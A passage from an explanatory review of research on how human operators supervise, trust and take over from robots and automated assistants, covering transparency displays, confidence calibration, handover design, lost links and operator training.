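An assistant can also report on the robot's surroundings. Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, tested this in an outdoor mock-up of a disaster site. Participants had five minutes to take a wheeled robot along a route and find as many victims as they could. There were two victims, one hidden away from the route. The robot could drive itself, and participants could take over at any time. Throughout, they also had to judge whether pairs of 3D shapes were identical or mirror images, a task that stood in for the other demands of an emergency.

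In one of two runs, the screen also showed three scores from 0 to 1, for radiation, signs of people nearby and noise in the laser sensor that the robot used to navigate. A companion paper, *A framework for semantics-based situational awareness during mobile robot deployments* (2025), explains how software computes them. The score for signs of people depends on which belongings the camera detects and how scattered they are. A phone or a set of keys counts for more than a backpack, because people usually carry them on the body. The laser score is

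score = 1 / (1 + e^(−5(v − 1)))

where v is the variance of the noise. A variance of 0.6 gives a score of 0.12, 1.0 gives 0.5 and 1.4 gives 0.88. The curve makes the score most sensitive in the middle of the range, where a warning is most useful. But 0.88 is not an 88% chance of failure. In the laboratory, a variance of 1.4 was already enough to stop the robot. An operator who reads the score as a probability would think the robot had some chance of carrying on.

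Ruan and colleagues recruited 16 people and analysed results from 14. With the scores on screen, participants switched between manual and autonomous driving sooner when the situation changed (p = 0.040), rated their workload lower (p = 0.007) and trusted their own awareness of the situation more (p = 0.031). They did not find significantly more victims (p = 0.102), and their accuracy on the shapes did not improve significantly.

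These results are promising but fragile. The researchers tested 12 measures without correcting for the number of tests, on the grounds that the study was exploratory. Under the strictest common correction, which requires a p-value below about 0.004, none of the three results would be significant. A rising score also set off a three-second warning sound, which may explain the faster switching equally well. Some participants waited for the sound to finish before acting, so it may also have slowed them. Greater trust in one's own awareness is an improvement only if that awareness is accurate, which the questionnaire could not establish.

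The scores may also have affected how people used the robot's autonomy. Participants with little trust in the system mostly let the robot drive when they had no scores, and mostly drove it themselves when they had them. Ruan and colleagues think the scores made people confident enough in their understanding of the scene to take control. If so, operators may let a machine drive itself even when they don't trust it, because they don't know enough about the scene to take over.

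### When a missing signal makes people step in

Operators can also rely too little on automation. For example, remote supervisors of automated cars may call for help when a car is only waiting for a passenger to get out. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) asked 24 people to watch video from three, five, seven or nine simulated cars at once and to hand over any stuck car to another operator.

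Each car's video had a border that was green when the car was moving, amber when it had stopped but would probably move again, and red when it might not be able to. The display also included a short text reason for the stop and a timer showing how long the car had been stationary. The border normally turned amber after ten seconds. The researchers removed this change in the last event for one car in each trial, expecting participants to miss more of the cars that needed help.

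Instead, participants intervened more often, both when the car needed help (p = 0.004) and when it didn't (p = 0.002). Bogg and Birrell suggest that people feel pressure to act when a car stays still, and that the amber border relieved this pressure by showing that the car had registered the stop. The longer a car stood still, the more likely people were to intervene (correlation 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, during stops that averaged 45 seconds. One participant explained that a deliberate stop began to seem like a malfunction as time passed without new information.

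There may be a simpler explanation. Participants had learned that a green border meant a moving car, so if the border stayed green while the timer counted upwards, the display contradicted itself and they had reason to suspect a fault. The altered event also always came at the end of a trial. The study is therefore better evidence about what happens when an expected signal fails to appear than about a display that never had one.

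The amber border also reduced interventions when cars needed help, so it made participants more willing to leave a car alone without clearly helping them tell a stuck car from a waiting one. The text messages were more informative. With them, participants helped 92% of the time when a car requested it and left the car alone 94% of the time when it didn't.

Bogg and Birrell recommend a confirming message when the car is performing as expected and no message when it is unsure. The confirming message seems sound, but showing nothing when the car is unsure is risky because a broken display or a lost connection also produces no message, and the operator can't tell these cases apart. A message such as "Stopped for 40 seconds, cause unknown, last update 2 seconds ago" would be safer. The timer is worth keeping for the same reason, but it measures how long the car has been still, not how old the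 picture is. A remote display needs to show both, since a frozen picture of a moving car looks the same as a live picture of a parked one.

### How much should a control room reveal?

Showing everything is impractical in a nuclear plant, where many automatic systems run at once. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports mixed results from tests of transparency in a full-scope simulator. Later reviewers count this research among the evidence that transparency improves experts' performance. But Skraaning and colleagues report that in one of the simulator experiments, from 2009, showing operators more about the automation overloaded them and distracted them from their main tasks.

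The same paper discusses what can happen when designers reveal too little. Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position made the nose more likely to rise too far. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down so that the aircraft would handle like the older models. MCAS had no display of its own, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual and conversion training. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed it down while the pilots struggled to counteract it.

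Automation can sometimes be hidden safely. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids silently, and Skraaning and colleagues credit it with saving thousands of lives a year. They leave open which systems can safely stay in the background. A reasonable rule would be to hide automation only if nobody will ever have to diagnose its failure or take over from it. MCAS should have been visible under that rule, because Boeing relied on pilots to correct it. A nuclear operator might not need a running account of every automatic valve, but would need to know which valves are under automatic control and when one has reached its limit.

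### Do explanations prevent over-reliance?

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested whether operators who can see an assistant's reasons notice when those reasons are bad. On each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles by weighing travel time, fuel and how easily others might detect the vehicle. Software called the Recommender advised them which vehicle to choose and was right 75% of the time.

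For half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the Recommender gave each of the three considerations. For the other half, it also showed graphs of the calculation, including which conditions, such as rain, the Recommender had taken into account and their predicted effect on each vehicle.

With the fuller display, students accepted correct advice more often, decided faster and trusted the Recommender more, but they did not reject wrong advice any more often. Their overall accuracy improved because most of the advice was correct and they rejected less of it. As an invented example, suppose the advice is correct in 75 of 100 missions, and that without an explanation people accept 80% of correct advice and reject 60% of wrong advice. They decide correctly on 60 + 15 = 75 missions. If an explanation raises acceptance of correct advice to 88%, they decide correctly on 66 + 15 =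 81. The explanation reduces under-reliance, but over-reliance is unchanged because people follow ten wrong recommendations in both cases.

The design of the display may be part of the reason. When the Recommender overlooked rain, its graph had no rain symbol, and a student had to compare the graph with the map to notice. Missing items are hard to spot. A display could instead list every condition on the map and leave an empty box beside any that the Recommender had not used. The list would have to come from another source, since the Recommender can't list a condition it has failed to detect.

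Other experiments suggest that explanations can do harm. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency made people accept more wrong advice and become worse at telling it from correct advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a meta-analysis in which transparency improved accuracy and situation awareness but also increased reliance on the automation. Gegoff and colleagues found that a fuller explanation helped people reject wrong advice when the assistant was fairly unreliable, but not when it was highly reliable. The likely reason is that people read explanations closely only when they already expect mistakes.

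This result is discouraging for the design of more reliable assistants. The Recommender was wrong on a quarter of missions, and students learned the right answer after each one, so they had good reason to be suspicious. An operator whose assistant is wrong once in 1,000 times has far less reason to study its graphs.

Letting operators choose how much they see doesn't seem to solve the problem. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that this choice made people no more accurate than a fixed setting. A military aviation study in the next section suggests that trust may depend more on how control is transferred than on the display. Another approach, covered later, is to have operators record their own judgement before they see the advice.

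An explanation is still useful because it keeps operators from rejecting good advice and gives them something to check. The explanation is much more likely to expose a mistake if the operator can compare it with evidence that did not pass through the assistant, such as a reading from the hand-held meter in the cabin.

### What a confidence figure has to mean

A confidence rating is meant to help the operator judge when to look more closely. In the same experiment, 67 of the 131 students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90% and 60%. The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

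The students did use the labels. When the label was "somewhat", they rejected more wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice and took longer. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

An earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which gave pilots advice about ice on the aircraft, had a better result. Pilots who saw the system's confidence for each case were less prone to follow wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that low confidence meant something different in that experiment. The pilots' system was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so rejecting that advice was usually correct. The students had only two options, so without other information, following advice that was right 60% of the time was still better than rejecting it. The label could only prompt them to check the advice, which took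 effort that they may not have used well.

Confidence figures may also be more useful to busy people. Tatasciore and colleagues note that the studies in which graded warnings helped gave participants a second task at the same time. That is closer to the position of an operator with several robots. (The paper has a published *Correction* (2025), which anyone reusing its exact figures should consult.)

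For any of this to work, the figure has to be *calibrated*. Among all the diagnoses an assistant gives with 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. Take the remote operator described earlier, whose three-minute check finds an error half the time, and suppose that an undetected error wastes an hour. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above

180 / (0.5 × 3,600) = 0.10

or one in ten. If the assistant displays 95% confidence, the operator will reasonably skip the check. But if only 80% of the diagnoses labelled 95% are correct, the true chance of an error is one in five. Each check would have saved six minutes on average for three minutes' work, and the operator has been misled by the number that was supposed to help.

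It takes many cases to check whether an assistant's stated confidence is accurate. An assistant that is right 90% of the time will still get 16 or fewer out of 20 cases right about 13% of the time, so a score of 16 out of 20 doesn't prove that a 90% label is wrong. The same 80% success rate over 200 cases would practically prove it.

An assistant's confidence scores can be well calibrated on average but far too high for rare faults. Suppose an assistant attaches 90% confidence to each of 1,000 diagnoses, and gets 855 of 900 common faults and 45 of 100 rare ones right. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its stated confidence, but it misdiagnoses more than half of the rare faults, where an isolated crew most needs help. An assistant that always displayed its average accuracy would also be perfectly calibrated, but operators could not use that figure to decide which diagnoses to check.

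Software that computes probabilities can still be badly calibrated if it starts from a false assumption, as it did in the example of the two valves.

A language model's stated confidence needs separate testing because the model generates it in the same way as the rest of the answer. When a model writes that it is 90% sure, nothing in that process guarantees that such answers are right nine times out of ten. The probabilities the model assigns to its words are no substitute, because they measure how likely the wording is, and the wording of a false statement can be very likely.

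A model can answer accurately and still give useless confidence figures, so developers have to test both. They have to record the stated confidence with each answer, group the answers by confidence and count how many in each group were correct. They should do this separately for different kinds of question, using the documents and live data that operators will have, and repeat it when the model or its instructions change.

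The ground test of NealAI, the assistant that an astronaut questioned from orbit, shows why the separate counts matter. NealAI was 76% accurate overall, but displaying that figure as its confidence would have badly misled an astronaut who couldn't find a menu, because NealAI nearly always failed when it misclassified a question about the screen layout. It couldn't have lowered the figure for those answers, because it had no means of detecting the misclassification.

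## Who should hold control, and how should it change hands?

A good display can show an operator that a machine needs help, but the operator also has to be able to take control in time. An overloaded operator may instead need to give the machine some of the work. *Variable autonomy* is a design that lets the division of work between operator and machine change during the task. The designer has to decide who may start a change and who may refuse one.

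### Three rules for switching

The simplest rule is that only the operator can switch control. For example, an operator might press a button to let a robot drive itself during a radio call. The machine normally can't refuse, though it should warn an operator who gives it a job it can't do. This rule fails when operators don't realise that they need help, or are too busy to ask for it. In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) point out that switching adds work just when the operator may already have too much, and that operators sometimes decide not to switch.

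If only the machine can switch control, its software needs a trigger it can measure, such as a sign of fatigue, a drop in the operator's performance, a change in the equipment or an emergency. In the strictest version, the operator can't refuse the switch. The change takes no effort from the operator, but it can be distracting or disorienting. Research that O'Hara and Higgins cite also found that people monitor changes of mode poorly and often don't know that one has happened. An operator might then push a stick that no longer does anything, or look away from a robot waiting for commands.

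When either the operator or the software can start a change of control, each can make up for the other's lapses. If the software detects that the operator has missed a necessary response or given a wrong one, it can warn the operator and act only if the warning has no effect. But software can easily misjudge what someone is doing. An operator who pushes a robot arm against a pipe may be making a mistake, or may be testing whether the pipe is loose. The designer therefore has to specify whose command takes priority in each kind of conflict. Otherwise, the software could stop the arm, the operator could restart it, and the software could stop it again.

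### Authority and the ability to use it

An operator may have the authority to stop a machine and still be unable to stop it in time. Intervention works only if

v + t + c < T

Here v is the video delay, t is the time the operator takes to notice and decide, c is the command delay, and T is the time left before the harm occurs.

Suppose an arm starts moving at 10 cm/s towards a pipe 40 cm away, so T is 4 seconds, and the operator takes 2 seconds to react. With a delay of half a second each way, the stop command arrives after 3 seconds, with 10 cm to spare. With a delay of 1.5 seconds each way, it arrives after 5 seconds, when the arm has already hit the pipe, even though the operator has the same authority as before.

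Someone who has been doing other work also needs more time, which means a larger t. In the offshore vessel experiment, unassisted people needed an average of about 26 seconds after an interruption. An operator who took that long couldn't save the pipe even with no delay. A rule that a person can always override the machine gives little protection here. It would be safer to let the machine stop by itself and leave the operator to decide what happens next.

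### When the operator does the switching

An experiment at the University of Birmingham suggests that operators can switch well between manual and autonomous control when they know what to expect. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) analysed results from 23 people who each drove a simulated robot through a maze and back three times, using a camera view and a map. In one run they steered with a joystick, and in another they clicked on destinations and the robot drove itself. In the remaining run, they could switch between the two methods at any time by pressing a button.

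Two disturbances made the task harder. In one part of the maze, noise in the laser sensor made the robot worse at locating itself and avoiding obstacles. In another, participants had to compare pairs of 3D shapes, as in the disaster-site study. The researchers told them to put the shapes ahead of driving, because people in pilot tests had ignored the shapes or guessed. These were the averages:

| Measure | Teleoperation | Autonomy | Operator switches |
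|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time (seconds) | 429.6 | 483.9 | 413.6 |
| Collisions | 2.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |
| Time for one set of shapes (seconds) | 41.7 | 39.5 | 39.3 |

Switching between teleoperation and autonomy was faster than using either alone, and led to about as few collisions as autonomy. It saved only 16 seconds (about 4%) compared with teleoperation, so its main benefit was fewer collisions. Most teleoperation collisions happened while people were working on the shapes. With the button, they could let the robot drive during that work and steer by hand where the sensor was noisy.

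A set of shapes took 33.2 seconds when people had no robot to look after, so even a robot that drove itself seems to have taken some of their attention. Participants found switching harder than autonomy, and described switching as "more stressful and demanding" but also "more fun".

The experiment favoured switching because the two disturbances never happened together, so either the person or the robot was always in a good position to drive. If the sensor had become noisy while the operator was judging shapes, neither would have been. Participants had also practised with both disturbances until they could finish a training course without a collision, whereas an operator who meets an unfamiliar fault may not recognise the need to switch.

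### When the machine does it

Chiou and colleagues also considered how software could decide when to take over. One method would compare the robot's speed towards its goal with the best speed it could achieve. If a robot that could approach its goal at 0.5 metres per second has managed only 0.1 for ten seconds, its operator may be distracted, but may also have slowed down to examine a crack. The method assumes that the software knows the goal and can cope with whatever is slowing the operator down.

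*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) compared letting the operator switch between teleoperation and remote monitoring with letting the robot do it. Participants worked with a robot in a simulated office while doing a second task. When the robot controlled the switch, they worked more efficiently and had a lower workload, but their situation awareness was worse than when they controlled it themselves. Participants rated their own awareness, so the scores may partly reflect how involved they felt. The result still suggests that designers should be cautious about automatic switching if the operator may later have to deal with a failure.

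Software can also suggest a change and leave the decision to the operator. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested this at a US Army aeromedical laboratory with 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. On a desktop computer, the aviators turned off warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a drifting circle on a target and balanced fuel between tanks, all at once. Software estimated their workload from the tasks in progress. It picked a task to automate when the estimate was too high and one to give back when the estimate was too low. The automation was deliberately imperfect, with a target score of 80% on three tasks and 85% on the fourth.

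In voluntary handover, a switch changed colour to suggest the change and the aviator decided. In forced handover, the software made the change, and the aviator could neither refuse it nor start one. A transparent display added a panel with the workload estimate and the thresholds for a change, while the opaque display had only the switches. Each aviator worked for ten minutes with every combination:

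| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated workload (out of 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Understanding of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Foreseeing what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Radio task score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
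| Share of gaze on the fuel task while automated | 18.0% | 12.4% | 33.3% | 13.6% |

Aviators understood the situation better with voluntary handover. The researchers measured this by freezing the simulation and asking questions, such as which tasks the automation had recently done. That question should be easier for people who made the changes themselves, and anyone who may have to take over needs to know the answer. The aviators also did much better on the radio task, perhaps because they could leave it to automation that did it better than they could.

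Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handover also improved trust, but the evidence is weaker. Trust ratings did not differ significantly. Aviators looked less at the automated fuel task, which they interpret as well-calibrated trust, but it could equally be complacency, since the automation scores only about 80%.

Unless the published averages are wrong, the study is a poor reason to hide this information from operators by making opaque displays the default, as the researchers recommend. They report that transparent displays raised workload and made people worse at multitasking and at foreseeing what came next. But the averages show that people did better at both with transparent displays and rated their workload almost the same. Only some measures, such as understanding, favoured the opaque display. The researchers based their conclusion on a statistical combination of many measures,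 which can show that two conditions differ without showing which is better.

### When the machine asks for help

Andersson and Othman (2026) studied requests to take over in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. They showed 33 people videos of a ground vehicle on a delivery, with a drone flying about ten seconds ahead. In one mission, the vehicle made every decision and people could only watch. In the other, it stopped at narrow gaps and prompted them to take over or let it continue.

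In all the requests analysed, the vehicle's live camera showed a clear route. The drone's earlier picture matched this in half of them and showed a truck or fallen logs in the way in the other half. People chose to take over in 31.8% of the requests with conflicting pictures and 7.6% of those with matching ones. They took an average of 3.6 seconds to decide, and the conflict did not make them significantly slower.

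The route was clear, so these takeovers were unnecessary, but caution is reasonable for someone who doesn't know which picture is newer. Several participants were unsure when the drone had taken its picture, and two thought the drone was following the vehicle. Andersson and Othman recommend showing the time difference between the two views. They also recommend an emergency stop, because an operator who can only answer requests can't respond to an obstacle that the vehicle has missed.

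Participants felt more responsible when they had to decide (3.85 out of 7, versus 2.94 when they only watched), and their mental workload did not change significantly. The workload result probably understates the work of taking over, because each scenario ended as soon as participants chose and nobody had to drive. We can't tell whether those who took over could have steered the vehicle through the gap.

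### Can changing the division of work help with failures?

O'Hara and Higgins use the term *adaptive automation* for any change in the degree of automation made during the work in response to the situation, whether the operator or the machine makes it. They found that it generally improved performance and operators' understanding of the automation. In more limited research, it also helped operators recognise automation failures and recover from them.

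The likely reason is that operators who regularly do part of the work stay in practice and know the state of the equipment. This fits the AutoCAMS results, where students improved at manual control if their assistant left some of it to them. An adaptive system could return work to the operator during quiet periods.

Each change of control can cause confusion, so more frequent changes aren't necessarily better. O'Hara and Higgins advise designers to keep each arrangement long enough for operators to keep track of who is doing what. They also report that adaptive systems are more effective when they follow the etiquette of a human crew. For example, a considerate colleague would wait until someone had finished a delicate movement before handing them another job, unless the job was urgent.

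### One handover, step by step

Suppose a robot is carrying a sample along a contaminated corridor at 0.2 metres per second while its operator writes notes. The software detects that the robot's estimate of its position is becoming less accurate. It predicts that the robot can drive safely for another 12 metres, or 60 seconds.

The robot first uses a sound and a message to alert the operator to take over within 60 seconds. This should be enough time if the operator needs about 26 seconds to get back into the task. With only ten seconds left, the robot should stop before requesting a takeover.

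The message also reports that the robot's position is uncertain by 40 cm, the sample is in the gripper, and the video is one second old. Below this, it lists two pending actions: a left turn in 3 metres, then lowering the arm. The software should cancel these at the handover unless the operator chooses to keep them. Otherwise, the arm might start to move while the operator is steering.

The operator accepts control by holding down a button for a second. Silencing the alarm doesn't count, because people can do that without reading the message. The software also checks that the controls are in a safe position, which could have prevented the loss of engine power at Nogales. If the operator is pushing the joystick, the transfer waits until the stick is back in the centre.

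The robot keeps control until the operator's acceptance arrives, then hands over control and sends a confirmation. The operator's screen shows "You have control" only after the confirmation arrives. The operator then makes a small movement to check. If the confirmation gets lost, the operator may think the robot is still driving while it is waiting for commands. Acknowledging the confirmation wouldn't fully solve this, because the acknowledgement could get lost too. So the robot should stay still after the handover until it receives a new command.

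If nobody accepts within 60 seconds, the robot stops, keeps hold of the sample and calls a second operator. Stopping is a sensible fallback in this corridor, but not for an aeroplane or a robot under an unstable roof, so designers need to choose a fallback for each stage of a job. They should also apply the same steps when the operator gives control back, and the software should reject the handover if the robot still can't locate itself.

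### When the link is lost

If the connection fails completely, the operator still has authority over the machine but cannot use it, so the machine needs a plan it can carry out alone. To make the loss detectable, the control station can send a short signal at regular intervals, and the machine can treat a long enough silence as a lost connection.

A longer time limit lets the vehicle travel further without contact. At 0.5 metres per second, it moves half a metre in one second and 5 metres in ten. But if the limit is too short, the vehicle will stop at every brief interruption, and its operators may be tempted to switch the protection off. Long silences may be normal for a rover on Mars, so its limit should depend on when the next contact is due.

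What the machine should do next depends on its situation. A ground robot can usually stop and wait, but if it has driven behind thick concrete, waiting may not restore the link. It could instead retrace its path to the last place with good reception, if it can still locate itself and the way is clear. A drone has to land or return before its battery runs out. An arm holding a load should keep its grip, since cutting power to its motors might make it drop the load. The machine also needs to check that its plan is still possible. At Nogales, the aircraft couldn't climb to a safe height because its engine was off.

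When the link returns, the machine should discard any old commands, because an instruction to drive forward that was safe two minutes ago may be dangerous now. The machine should then report what it did while disconnected and wait for the operator to accept control again.

### Observable, predictable and directable

A handover requires the operator and the machine to exchange information. Jonker, van Riemsdijk, Sierhuis and their co-authors propose a method called *coactive design*, which starts from this mutual dependence. It aims to make robots work more like teammates and less like remote-controlled tools or independent machines. Its three requirements apply to both the person and the robot.

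*Observability* means that each party can detect the relevant parts of the other's state. In the corridor, the operator can see how uncertain the robot's position is, and the robot can detect whether anyone is at the controls. *Predictability* means that each can anticipate what the other will do. The operator knows the robot will stop after 60 seconds, and the robot's software has a realistic estimate of how long the operator will take to respond. *Directability* means that each can influence what the other does. The operator can tell the robot to keep to the left wall without taking over the driving, and the robot can send the operator a request for help.

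A system can meet one requirement and fail another. When the Army aviators had a transparent display and forced handover, they could see the thresholds for a change of control but couldn't refuse it. The Chalmers participants could see the drone's picture but not how old the picture was, so they could observe only part of what they needed.

Coactive design leads to another objection to levels of automation. Suppose two robots each propose a movement and carry it out unless the operator vetoes it within five seconds, which puts them at the same level. One displays its planned path and accepts an instruction to pass to the left of an obstacle. The other displays only a countdown, so the operator can allow the movement or stop it but can't correct it. The first robot's operator is much better able to deal with a bad plan, but a designer who considers only the level would miss this difference.

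This is a good objection to using levels as the main guide to design. Levels are still useful for specifying whether a machine may act without consent, and for comparing systems in experiments. A designer could use a level to decide who has authority at each point in a job, then use the three requirements to check whether that person can exercise it.

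## How can operators stay able to check the assistant and work without it?

An operator with the authority to overrule an assistant may still miss its mistake, or may have lost the skill to do the job instead. These problems need different remedies because questioning a diagnosis and steering a robot arm by hand are separate skills, and practising one won't teach the other.

### Training with deliberate failures

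Warnings alone do little to prevent over-reliance. The AutoCAMS students all heard that their assistant could be wrong, but many still followed its first wrong diagnosis. Trainers can also let operators see the assistant fail.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tried this in 2008 with 24 people on the same simulator. Some trainees encountered wrong diagnoses during practice, while the others were only told that failures were possible. Those who had seen failures later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not perfectly. The experiment was too small to show whether the training also prevented wrong repairs. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants, or about five people, followed a wrong diagnosis. If each group had 12 members, those five would be split four to one or more unevenly by chance about a third of the time. The larger 2012 experiment is better evidence that people who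 have seen a failure are harder to mislead.

Training for one kind of failure may not protect against another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report an experiment with 23 engineering students whose assistant both raised the alarm and diagnosed the fault. During training, one group faced ten faults, two of which triggered no alarm. They had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback. The other group was only told that failures could happen. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The assistant missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

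| Measure | Saw missed alarms in training | Only heard about failures |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 18% | 22% |

The training worked well for missed alarms but didn't help with wrong diagnoses. About 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. The Berlin team had earlier found that students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch the readings any more closely while the alarm was silent. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the assistant performs. For an assistant that also moves equipment, this would presumably include wrong movements.

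The group without the training caught up after a single missed alarm, which suggests that operators would learn the same lesson at work. Learning it in a simulator avoids the damage that a first missed alarm at work could cause.

This remedy has limits. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The AutoCAMS results are consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", because an early failure did not protect every student. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts, since these experiments followed people for about two hours after the training or the early failure, and an operator may need the lesson a year later.

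Trainers can also show trainees too many failures. Two failures in ten faults is far more than a good assistant would produce, and trainees who think that rate is normal may start to reject correct advice. Telling them the real error rate afterwards should help. The number of readings a trainee opens is also a poor measure of performance. Students in the first 2012 experiment gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening over 90% of the essential ones. That was sensible, so a trainer should instead ask whether the trainee opened the readings that could contradict the diagnosis, and what those readings were.

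### Deciding before seeing the advice

A designer can also change the order of the work so that operators decide before the assistant's answer can influence them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to replace, and with what, to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice. In one version, people chose before seeing the advice and could then revise their choice. In another, they had to wait for the advice, and in a third, they saw it only if they asked.

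People followed wrong advice less often with these versions than when the advice and an explanation appeared immediately. But they gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced over-reliance the most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the operators who most need the method may benefit least from it.

Choosing food is very different from running a robot, and an operator who dislikes a compulsory step for years may find a way round it, such as typing any diagnosis to unlock the assistant's. The time the step takes also matters. Suppose an operator working unaided diagnoses 91% of faults correctly, as the AutoCAMS students without an assistant did, and the assistant diagnoses 99% correctly. If their errors are independent, then in every 1,000 faults there will be about 89 that only the assistant gets right and about nine that only the operator gets right.

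An operator who always kept their own answer would therefore do much worse than one who always accepted the assistant's. Disagreements are still worth checking, because those 98 cases contain nine of the assistant's ten errors. But to find them, the operator has to make all 1,000 diagnoses. At an extra 30 seconds each, that takes more than eight hours, which is nearly as much time as catching the nine errors would save if each would have wasted an hour. The effort is much more worthwhile when an error could strand a robot for a month. Where errors have minor consequences, operators could diagnose just a small sample of faults themselves, mainly to maintain their skill. Urgent collision warnings should never wait for the operator's prediction.

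*Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues, 2025) proposes a looser arrangement for remotely operated ports. The software would negotiate constraints with operators and adapt its plan to what they know, instead of giving them a finished docking schedule. Operators who have to name the constraints must think about the plan before accepting it, which might bring some of the same benefit with less irritation. This is a position paper with no experiment.

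### Adjusting trust during a mission

Trust can change a lot during a mission, after training is over. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) propose that software continuously estimate trust while people and robots work together in dangerous places, and respond when trust is too low or too high for the next task. They call this *satisficing* trust, which means keeping it good enough for the task.

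Before the mission, the team would fill in a survey, learn where the robots are likely to fail and agree when control should pass to a person. Questionnaires would be a nuisance during a search, so the software would then rely on indirect signs, such as how often someone delegates a task to the robot or overrides it. Some teams might also wear heart-rate or eye-tracking sensors. The software would sort each measurement into one of a few states, for example "synchronised", "nominal" or "asynchronous" for how well a person's movements match the robot's. It would then use a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, to update its estimate of how much that person trusts the robot.

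If trust is too low, the robot might explain itself, apologise or stay closer to the person. If trust is too high, it might warn that the next task could exceed its abilities. The team can also reduce the trust a task requires by giving a person more control. Webb and Hunt would do this with an unreliable drone flying near civilians, but might let a slow rover map an empty building by itself.

Nobody appears to have tested the whole process. Its main support is a study by Webb, Hunt and others of 22 people, who each worked with two robots in a space of about 200 square metres. The researchers tracked everyone's movements by ultrasound and deliberately interrupted communications for some participants. Changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust," one participant said of the interruption.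 The correlation is a promising sign that movement could be used to measure trust, but it doesn't show that adjusting trust during a mission leads to better decisions. The measure also wouldn't work for an operator at a console 100 kilometres away, who isn't moving around with the robot.

Webb and Hunt suggest that heavy reliance on a robot with few interventions may indicate strong trust in its abilities. But an operator who relies on a good robot and one who over-relies on a bad one can both behave this way. To tell them apart, the software would need the robot's error rate in the present conditions. Without it, trust repair could do harm, because an apology or a confident explanation might win back an operator who was right to doubt the robot.

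An operator's trust in the assistant also doesn't reliably predict how much they check it, as the second AutoCAMS experiment showed. A control room might do better to record what operators actually check. If an operator accepts three diagnoses in a row without opening the reading that could contradict them, the software could show that reading beside the fourth. This suggestion also needs testing, but it would give the operator evidence instead of trying to change how they feel about the robot.

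### What happens to skills over months and years

No published study seems to have followed remote operators for months or years and then tested them without their assistant. The AutoCAMS experiments were far too short to show long-term effects. The best available evidence comes from airline pilots and from doctors who examine the bowel with a camera.

Pilots supervise automation for most of a flight and sometimes have to take over. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control skills were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out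 the next step in the route and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

Haslbeck and Hoermann found a clearer loss of manual control in *Flying the Needles* (2016). In their study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an instrument approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots followed the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots, who make many more landings. Lack of practice is the obvious explanation, although the two groups also fly different aircraft and work different hours. Because the researchers tested each pilot only once, they could not measure whether any pilot's skill had declined over time.

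These two studies conflict less than they seem to, because flying an aircraft adequately is easier than following an approach path precisely, and a pilot could do the first but not the second. The study by Casner and colleagues suggests that remote operators need to practise more than handling the controls. An operator who can still move an arm smoothly may have lost the habit of working out where it is when the map disappears.

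The colonoscopy study comes closer to measuring a change over time. In a colonoscopy, doctors move a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before with 648 from the three months after, all done without the software. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

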